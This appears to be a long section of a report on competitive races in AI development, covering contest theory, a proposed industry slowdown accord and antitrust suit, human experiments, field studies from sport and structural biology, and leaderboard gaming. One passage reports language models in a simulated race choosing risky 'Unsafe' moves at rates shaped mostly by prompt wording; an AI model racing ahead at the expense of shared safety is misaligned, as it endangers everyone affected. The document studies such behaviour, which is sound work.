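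A fall of 21 points is still more than one laboratory could achieve by almost stopping its research. But the accord does not require any particular level of safety spending, so the figure shows what audits might achieve only if they increased that spending fivefold. Audits could also make safety research more productive, but in Gan's calculations racing laboratories respond to this by going faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

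Inspection theory points to another weakness in the accord. A company that fails an audit pays no fine and keeps whatever it wins, so in the tournament calculation no inspection rate would deter it from cutting corners. Audits could still help companies find problems they want to fix, or damage the reputation of a company whose failure became known.

### The case against a common rule

A rule that slows every developer equally protects those already in front, because each company keeps its lead and a newcomer under the same limit has little chance of catching up. Gan's common rule sets the speed that would maximize the laboratories' combined profit, which is also the speed a cartel would choose. Customers would get more computing power for existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model leaves out prices and demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Established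 companies can also use models in which more rivals increase the danger as a convenient argument for keeping others out.

Nearly all of these models also assume a race with one outright winner. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out this bias in the literature and suggests that shared safety tests or joint attempts to find flaws in AI models could favour cooperation instead. If the prize is more widely shared than the contest models assume, they will overstate how much a common rule adds to such measures.

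Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which are a harder problem, but his formulas can show what would happen if one of the three laboratories were abroad and ignored the rule. If that laboratory kept spending half of its computing power on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39 percent, far below 75 percent. But it would finish 51 months before the others and win the prize about 96 percent of the time. A government that feared a rival's victory could therefore reject a rule that made everyone safer. The calculation assumes that the foreign laboratory has as much computing power as the others and learns nothing from them. If it depends on copying the leaders instead, slowing them would slow it too.

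An international rule would solve this problem, but governments disagree about whether to have one. In February 2026, the head of the US delegation to a summit in India spoke of rejecting global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. The main obstacle is the widening divide between the US and China, the subject of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), published the same month.

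Companies that agree on a rule may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies coordinated a slowdown that would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

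The main evidence in the complaint is public. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to start working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times version of the article (2026).

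The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," not to a company slowing down by itself. In Gan's model, however, individual restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and the company that slows down is less likely to win. The subscribers would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they have more at stake than the value of their subscriptions.

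Gan notes that the US Department of Justice applies a rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which means weighing their effects on competition. He argues for treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. But he accepts that his model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies could use safety meetings to settle other matters, and the accord commits its signatories to meet regularly.

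Legislation would make a private agreement unnecessary. The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law could also bind companies that never signed an agreement and impose penalties large enough to deter violations, although lawmakers would still have to decide how much delay the danger justified.

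## What laboratory experiments found

The remedies in these models work by changing rivals' incentives, so they depend on people responding to a contest roughly as modelled. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories since the late 1980s, mostly with raffles for small sums of money.

### Spending too much

In a typical experiment, participants receive some money and decide how much to spend on a raffle against one or more others. A computer draws the winner, everyone loses what they spent, and they play again, often against new opponents. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than in the Nash equilibrium. The median excess was 72 percent.

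If two rivals compete for a prize of 100 and both overspend by 72 percent, each spends 43 instead of 25 and gains an average of 7 instead of 25. If three or more rivals overspend by the same percentage, their total spending exceeds the value of the prize, so they lose money on average. Participants in several of the studies did lose money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by spending nothing.

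People also overspend in all-pay auctions, but their average effort in rank-order tournaments is close to the prediction. This may be because the rising cost of effort in those tournaments quickly makes large mistakes expensive.

Overspending grows with the number of contestants. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues that Sheremeta describes, contestants overspent by 30 percent when two competed, 61 percent when four did and 230 percent when nine did. The table shows these figures as shares of the prize.

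| Contestants | Each spends in equilibrium | Each actually spent | Total actually spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 65% |
| 4 | 19% | 30% | 121% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% | 293% |

Participants spent about as much against eight opponents as against one, although in theory they should have spent less than half as much against eight. Polborn's finding that a third developer can make the others more careful also depends on rivals reducing their effort when they face more competitors, so it may not hold for people who respond as these participants did.

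Economists have several explanations for overspending, one of which is that people make mistakes. Sheremeta tested this with four-player raffles for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is to spend 22.5. Participants who received 60 to play with spent 29.3 on average, and those who received 40 spent 21.0. The amount they received should not have mattered, since both groups could afford 22.5. Someone who picked a number at random would have averaged 30 in the first group and 20 in the second, close to the actual results. Sheremeta acknowledges that having more money may also make people more willing to spend it. Mistakes lose participants little money in this game, which makes them harder to unlearn. A participant who spends 45 while the others spend 22.5 still gains 3 on average, compared with 7.5 in equilibrium.

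Some people also enjoy winning. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered participants a raffle with a prize of zero, and more than 40 percent of them spent money on it. Those who spent more on it also tended to spend more on real prizes. They may have been confused or thought the experimenter expected them to take part, but enjoying winning would have the same effect as a larger prize V.

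Other participants care about doing better than their opponents. In a two-player raffle, someone who dislikes a rival gaining a dollar as much as losing 72 cents would spend 43 instead of 25, which is enough to account for all of the median excess spending. This preference resembles enmity, but the participants had no history with their opponents.

Experiments that change the rules give some idea of why people overspend. When experimenters divide the prize in proportion to spending instead of drawing a winner, the equilibrium stays the same but people spend closer to it. This could be because nobody wins outright, which removes the pleasure of winning, or because participants are less confused about how their spending affects their earnings. People also overspend less against computer opponents whose moves they know in advance.

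Participants were better at agreeing to limit competition than theory predicts. When two contestants could talk, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In other experiments, they often settled the prize with a coin toss, even when one of them was stronger or the result wasn't binding. A promise like the one the two bakeries could have made may therefore be easier to keep than the models predict, at least between two parties who can talk and have little at stake.

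### Taking risks to win

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two contestants who choose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. In their model, the best choice depends on whether one contestant has a lead and whether the contestants' risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. Participants in their experiment mostly behaved as the model predicted.

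Whether the leader should gamble when the laggard does depends on how closely their results are correlated. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead. The safe strategy adds nothing to a contestant's score, and the risky one adds a normally distributed amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. If only the laggard gambles, the leader wins 84 percent of the time. If both gamble and their results are independent, the leader wins 76 percent of the time, so it should play safe. But if their results have a correlation of 0.9, the leader wins 99 percent of the time. In this example, copying the laggard's gamble is better than playing safe whenever the correlation is above one half.

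AI laboratories that use similar methods may find that their gambles succeed or fail together. If a trailing laboratory adopts an unproven training method, the leader can protect its lead by adopting it too, since the method will probably work for both or for neither. The usual advice that leaders should avoid risk assumes that rivals' gambles are largely independent.

According to the literature review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants in other tournament experiments, including one by Eriksen and Kvaløy, often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took a larger share of the prize. The results also varied with the rules and with participants' earlier wins and losses. Few experiments have studied races with many rounds, though Zizzo ran one on patent races in 2002.

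### An AI race between people

*Falling Behind* reports how people played the race in which a Safe move is worth 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. Two strangers, matched online, each play a company developing a technology. In every round, they choose a move at the same time and then see each other's choice, progress and risk. An Unsafe move also pays 1.4 units more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

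The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the two are level, each wins half of that. A company that wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race, while a company that finishes behind faces no such risk. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

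The table gives a company's expected earnings in a race of average length, nine rounds, if each company makes the same choice throughout.

| Cap on risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher caps, the companies earn far more if both are always safe. But this is not an equilibrium, because a single Unsafe move puts a company half a step ahead of an always-safe rival, which is enough to win. Even at the 90 percent cap, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the company expects to earn about 99 units instead of 59.

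The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at the 10 percent cap, 55.8 percent at 60 and 56.4 percent at 90. (The caption of one figure in the paper gives the opposite order, but the summary statistics and regressions agree on this one.)

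The experiment supported neither of the two main hypotheses that the researchers had registered before collecting data. The first was that people would act more safely at the 90 percent cap than at the 60 percent cap. The second was that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. Participants at this cap chose Unsafe more often than the others, by a margin that is only just statistically significant. They also differed in other ways, with South Africans making up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent cap and 43 percent at the 90 percent cap. In regressions that account for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the cap has no significant effect.

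Someone choosing at random would pick Unsafe half the time, close to 56 percent. Participants' choices also seem very noisy when compared with the researchers' evolutionary model, in which profitable strategies spread. When profit strongly influences which strategies spread, the model gives Unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three caps, according to the reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The model comes close to the human data only when profit has little influence and strategies often change at random.

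The model's drop to 2 percent at the highest cap depends on an odd feature of the rules, which can make losing on purpose more profitable. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a company that plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, escapes the setback and keeps about 17 units. Matching the rival throughout would bring an expected 7.

### Reacting to a rival and falling behind

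When the registered hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent.

The experiment paired strangers at random, so this link probably reflects some kind of reaction between them, but it is less clear what they were reacting to. The researchers had registered in advance a type of regression that allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout the race. The effect of the rival's last move is much smaller in that type of regression and just misses statistical significance. Participants may have been responding to everything the rival had done so far.

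The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence on this is weaker. The effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round. The table uses the researchers' fullest regression.

| Participant's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
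| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Laggards were thus more likely than leaders to choose Unsafe if their previous move was Safe, but less likely if it was Unsafe. The estimate in the first row is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each participant's first move.

Even that estimate may not reflect a fear of falling behind. A company that is sure to lose faces no setback, so it can collect the extra 1.4 units a round without any risk. Players also get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders may be people who would choose it in any position, which could explain the last two rows. Giving randomly chosen players a head start could separate the effect of being ahead from a tendency to choose Unsafe.

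### What the experiment could not test

Every participant had a rival and competed under the same rules, so measuring the effect of competition itself would require a version without a rival. Suppose a lone player were certain of the 100 units unless a setback occurred. In nine rounds, a first Unsafe move would add 1.4 units but reduce the expected prize by about 7 units at the 60 percent cap and 11 at the 90 percent cap. A player who wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore always choose Safe at those caps. Competition may still not explain all the Unsafe choices at the higher caps, because people in contest experiments make so many mistakes that a lone player might often choose Unsafe too.

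A setback also harmed only the company that suffered it, so participants' risk-taking did not endanger their rivals, as it would if they faced a common hazard. Participants could also avoid the danger by letting the other company win, which would not protect them from a common hazard. The experiment would be closer to the situation that worries people about AI if one company's setback wiped out both companies' earnings.

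The stakes were small as well. The winner of an average-length race could lose at most about £2.40, and participants kept a fixed payment of £2 whatever happened. Sheremeta reports that people spend less in raffles when they earned the money than when the experimenter gave it to them, so free money may encourage risk-taking here too. The results are therefore better evidence that people react to a rival than of how much danger they would accept with their company or life at stake.

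### The same race between language models

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time.

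The models also responded differently to risk. The table compares the Unsafe rates of five models over the whole race with human rates from the second round onward. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
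| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the 10 percent cap and almost never at the 90 percent cap. It chose Unsafe about a third of the time overall, which suggests that it was mostly safe at the 60 percent cap too. This is close to the pattern that gives two companies the highest combined earnings, since they earn slightly more when both are unsafe at the lowest cap and much more when both are safe at the others. A model playing against its own copy can reach this outcome without any agreement, because both copies tend to make the same choice. It might do much worse against a different model.

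GPT-5.4-nano's average over the first five rounds, 54 percent, was almost the same as people's, but the two played differently. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict each next move, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers also sorted all the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Researchers who used one of these models as a stand-in for human developers would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

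For most models, instructions had a much larger effect than the cap on risk. In separate runs, the researchers told models how much risk their company's executive liked to take, using six descriptions from very cautious to very daring. Switching from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with how often they chose Unsafe.

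It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The main test of understanding used another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent.

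Qwen's choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. The researchers then replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story affected Qwen's choices when P meant Safe but not when Q did. A model that calculated its best move from the rules would not behave this way, so a low Unsafe rate may reflect the wording more than caution.

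Two of the OpenAI models also played in races with three, four and five companies. Their Unsafe rates did not rise or fall steadily as the number of companies increased.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was in last place and 20 percent when it was in the lead. With the most daring descriptions, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). The researchers suspect this reversal comes from the same selection that affects the human data, since companies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference.

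Adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and made the prompt longer, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an extra rival. They therefore cannot settle whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, a point on which the theoretical models' predictions differ. A better test would keep the payoffs from each round fixed, vary only the number of companies, and compare a danger that each company faces alone with one that they all share.

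## What studies of sport, science and business found

The players in those experiments could lose only a few pounds. Racing drivers, weightlifters and biologists compete for medals, money and careers, so their choices may be a better guide to how companies behave in a race. But researchers can rarely assign rivals at random outside a laboratory, so each study needs a comparison that separates the effect of competition from the effects of other factors that vary with it.

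### Prize gaps and crashes in motor racing

Promoters of stock-car races set a prize for each finishing position in advance, which makes every race a rank-order tournament. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, compared 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the leading American series. They measured the prize gap as the average prize for the top 20 drivers minus the average for the rest, and this gap ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, which drivers run slowly and without overtaking while crews clear debris from the track.

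Over the whole range, the prize gap had almost no relationship with caution laps. Becker and Huselid found a pattern only when they split the races at a gap of about $14,000. Each extra $1,000 was associated with 4.5 more caution laps above that level, over 10 percent of the average, and with 5.5 fewer below it.

The upper estimate rests on very little data, because only three races had a gap above $13,000. It also weakens considerably if the analysis includes the Daytona race, which had the largest prizes. The lower estimate implies that raising the gap from its smallest value to $14,000 would remove about 32 caution laps, when the average race had 38. Bigger prize gaps are unlikely to make drivers that much more careful, so the races probably differed in other ways.

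The effect of prizes on speed is better established. *Prize Structure and Performance* (Humphreys and Frick, 2019) studied 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009 and found higher average speeds where the gaps between prizes were larger, after allowing for track length, the number of entrants and cautions. This supports Lazear and Rosen's prediction about effort. It is weaker evidence about danger, since teams can also go faster by preparing better cars.

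Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, studied NASCAR drivers from 1990 to 2003. A driver was more likely to crash when rivals just below him in the rankings were close enough to take his position. Close rivals just above him had a smaller effect. The effect of rivals below was largest when the rankings changed little from race to race, possibly because drivers then paid more attention to their nearest rivals.

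The danger of crashing was greatest for drivers with a position to defend, which does not fit the simple prediction that leaders avoid risk and laggards gamble. But crashes do not show whether threatened drivers chose to take more risks or just drove worse under pressure. Closely ranked drivers may also spend more of the race near each other on the track, although that alone would not explain why rivals ranked below a driver mattered more than those ranked above.

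Formula 1 drivers also collide more often with rivals like themselves. Piezunka and colleagues (2018) found, according to a summary by the management scholar Henrich Greve, that drivers of similar age were especially likely to collide if they also had similar status, ranked highly and were racing late in the season. This agrees with the theory that competition is fiercest between equals with a lot at stake.

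### Who gambles in weightlifting

Researchers can tell a gamble from a mistake in weightlifting because athletes announce each weight before they attempt it. Each athlete has six attempts, and only the best successful lift of each type counts. A heavier lift earns a higher score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Genakos and Pagliero used records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's attempts at different stages of the same competition, as the athlete's place rose and fell. This keeps differences in ability and training between athletes from affecting the comparison.

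| Place before the attempt | Extra weight compared with being first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, and by 17th they took about as little as the leader. This matches the theory that gambling helps a competitor most when they are moderately behind. The largest changes in risk-taking from one rank to the next also fit the theory, since the leader cannot move up, while an athlete in fourth place can win a medal by doing so.

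The main doubt is about the size of the effect, because an athlete's place depends on earlier attempts in the same competition, which could distort the comparison. When Genakos and Pagliero correct for this, the extra weight in sixth place doubles to at least 1.8 kg, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Even that adds only a modest risk, since each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, or about two points for 1.8 kg.

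Weightlifters also responded to how close their rivals were. Those close behind the rival above and well ahead of the rival below attempted 1.2 kg more than usual, while those far behind the rival above and just ahead of the rival below attempted 1.2 kg less. Weightlifters therefore take less risk when a rival is close behind, although racing drivers in that position crash more.

Another result from the study may explain the difference. When attempting the same weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think that leaders perform worse under pressure, and they find that tiredness explains little of the gap. If pressure affects drivers in the same way, a threatened driver could crash more often without choosing to take more risk. Pressure from a close rival could likewise cause a leading AI company to make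 more mistakes, even if it were trying to be careful.

*Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* used a natural experiment among professional teams to test whether leaders put in more effort, whether leaders engage in sabotage and whether laggards take more risks. The data did not support any of these predicted effects.

Risk-taking can also depend on who the opponent is. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) analysed play-by-play records from American professional football and found that teams took more risks against rivals than against other opponents. In a related laboratory experiment, rivalry also increased physiological arousal and made people focus more on what they could gain. The result resembles the effect of enmity in the race models, although a win over a traditional rival may also be worth more in the standings.

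### Races to publish a protein's shape

Biologists who work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein compete to publish it first, and a hurried structure can be less accurate. This is the closest case to a research race in which rivals choose how careful to be. Structural biologists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and scores each structure's quality. Researchers can therefore measure how much biologists hurried and how much accuracy they lost, which would be impossible in most sciences.

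*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first determined for its protein. To find a structure, a team grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays, and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. A team that spends longer on the crystal or the model can get a better structure.

Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure. Their quality index combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the team set aside, and what share of the protein's angles are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a team cannot exaggerate them.

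Competition was harder to measure. A race can be identified afterward if a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public, which happened for about 8 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories. But a team hurries because of the rivals it expects, whether or not they exist. Hill and Stein therefore measured expected competition by predicting how often other scientists would cite a structure, using facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. In their theory, promising proteins attract more teams, so scientists working on them should expect more competition.

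In ordinary laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were in races about 10 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for proteins at the 10th percentile. Teams finished the structures of the more promising proteins two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Careless laboratories choosing popular proteins cannot explain the whole difference in quality, because the same senior scientist's structures were also about half a standard deviation worse when the protein was more promising.

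Structures of promising proteins could be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for the proteins' size and weight reduces the quality gap by only a tenth, but those measures may miss other kinds of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that aim to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other teams, so they had less to gain from being first. If difficulty alone explained the gap, it should be just as large in the consortia.

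| Change from the least to the most promising proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Consortia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Consortia spent more time on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein use the last column as their estimate of the effect of competition. They regard the quality figure as a lower bound because the consortia may also have raced a little.

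The comparison depends on promising proteins being harder than others by the same amount for both groups. That is uncertain because consortia chose their own targets, worked on smaller proteins and had larger teams. They also finished in about seven months on average, compared with 20 months for ordinary laboratories, partly because they seldom wrote a paper. These times include writing, so ordinary laboratories that hurried may have saved some of the time by writing faster rather than by doing less careful science.

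### Expecting a rival

More awkwardly, structures in actual races were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than others of similar complexity, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of races, which is a poor guide to how much competition a team expected.

Their survey of 309 structural biologists supports that explanation. Respondents imagined having promising early results and estimated the chance that another team was working on a very similar project. The average estimate was 72 percent if they expected to publish in a top journal and 57 percent if they expected a middling one. Both are far above the 8 percent of structures that ended up in races visible in the archive. The archive misses rivals who gave up early, but scientists may also be hurrying to beat rivals who do not exist. Arbel and Tokson warn that the same kind of mistake,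 believing in an AI race that does not exist, could create one.

The survey also randomly varied how much competition scientists expected, which was not possible with the archive. Scientists who read that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. Their plans to check the work changed much less. An index of six kinds of check, from repeating key experiments to proofreading, fell by 3.4 percent, and the two kinds that involved more experiments fell by 5 to 10 percent.

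Skipped checks therefore seem unlikely to account for most of the six months. The scientists may have planned to work longer hours or put other projects aside, in which case competition increased effort more than it reduced care. But they were answering questions about an imaginary project, about a tenth of the people who received the survey replied, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would cut corners. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in other fields, receiving 8,237 replies in all to the same questions, and found that expected competition shortened projects in every field and reduced checks in most.

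Coming second in these races still has considerable value. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, losing teams were nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. If competition does explain the lower quality, a fairly small gap in rewards between first and second place was enough to produce it.

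### What hurried structures cost

The lost quality matters when designing a drug around a protein, which requires an accurate structure. By one common standard, about 35 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories do not show enough detail for this. Other teams often solve the same protein again, and their later versions close about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition. But the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average and usually requires a new crystal and experiment.

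Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. They count the repeats as a cost of racing, but better equipment would probably have made some of them worthwhile anyway, so the true cost may be lower. However, the estimate leaves out the cost of waiting for a usable structure.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding these races. In the field's early days, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave it to finish the work. Growing the crystals was the most uncertain step, so a second team would have added little after that except pressure to hurry. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret. A voluntary agreement among AI laboratories would also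 become harder to enforce if more companies joined the race.

### When customers want less care

Competition for customers can reduce care even when there is no contest for a prize. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in the United States. Stations with more local competitors had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The main doubt is that areas with many stations may have different cars and drivers, which could affect pass rates even if every inspector were equally strict.

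Most drivers want their car to pass, so leniency itself attracted customers to the inspection stations. The stations were not giving up care to do better on some other measure of performance, as a biologist does who skips a check to save time but would happily have both the time and the check. If drivers preferred strict inspectors, more competition should have made the tests stricter.

These findings therefore support a theory about pleasing customers, which calls for a different remedy. A smaller gap between what winners and losers receive would help the biologists, but an inspector's incentives depend on who chooses and pays the inspector. The closest parallel in AI is an outside auditor that competes for a developer's business, as auditors might under the White House Accord.

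### When a failure would harm every rival

None of these competitors faced a danger shared by all of them. A weightlifter who attempts too much loses only that lift. A driver who crashes may take a few others out of the race, but the season continues. A biologist who publishes a poor protein structure still gets credit for being first, and whoever solves the protein again has to do the work of correcting it. The biologist is the most like an AI developer, because much of the harm from a developer's carelessness would also fall on other people.

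A catastrophe would differ because the winner would also lose the prize. As in the race models, whether this would make developers more careful than the biologists depends partly on whether they expect their restraint to influence their rivals. The field studies cannot test this, because no athlete or scientist in them could end the competition for everyone.

The size of the effects is also a poor guide to races that risk catastrophe. Hill and Stein could measure lost quality because thousands of flawed structures remained available for others to examine and improve, but there might be no second attempt after a catastrophe.

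The way people respond when they expect a rival could carry over to AI development. Hill and Stein expect rushed, lower-quality work where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, where coming second is a real disadvantage, and where quality depends on steady work rather than sudden breakthroughs. The first two conditions plausibly hold for the leading AI companies. The third holds for some safety work, such as testing a finished model for known faults, where testers are likely to find more faults with each extra month. It may not hold for controlling systems much more capable than today's. If that requires a new idea, a few more months of testing might not solve the problem even if competition allowed them.

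## Do AI developers behave as the models say?

In most race models, one winner takes the whole prize. In today's AI market, several companies sell competing AI systems and attract large investments. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors are unlikely to have paid that much if they expected a rival to take the whole market, although some may have been betting that Anthropic would take it.

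OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) favours a market in which "many companies can succeed" over a race with a single winner. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told employees about a possible future in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs," the chips that AI runs on. This is one of three paths described in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has a reason to race even if the market currently has room for several companies.

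### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI are short. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the Americans closely. The article calls following closely "drafting," as in cycling, where riding behind the leader saves energy. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, or steal secrets.

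Drafting reduces what a leader loses by slowing down. Suppose drafting gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies delayed each new model by another six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on computing power would shrink the Americans' lead more, but by less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by less than a third of a step.

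Race models usually assume that the trailing developer advances on its own. This assumption is probably more accurate for two American companies a few weeks apart, where the leader also has little time to spend on safety before the other catches up.

### How developers keep score

Developers, customers and investors judge who is ahead largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Public leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores, or by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. A developer can therefore gain by raising its model's measured performance without improving the model.

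A developer can improve its chance of topping a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the voting site Chatbot Arena, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 and a rival's single entry were equally good, and only luck separated their scores, each of the 28 would be equally likely to come first, so Meta would beat its rival 96 percent of the time.

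Another way is to work on the score itself. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which entrants divide their effort between creative work, which depends on skill, and mechanical work, such as trying out thousands of settings. The organiser wants creative work but sees only the score. In the model, competition leads weaker entrants, but not stronger ones, to do more mechanical work than they would alone. As AI makes mechanical work more productive, mechanical work can crowd out creative work until scores no longer show who is skilled.

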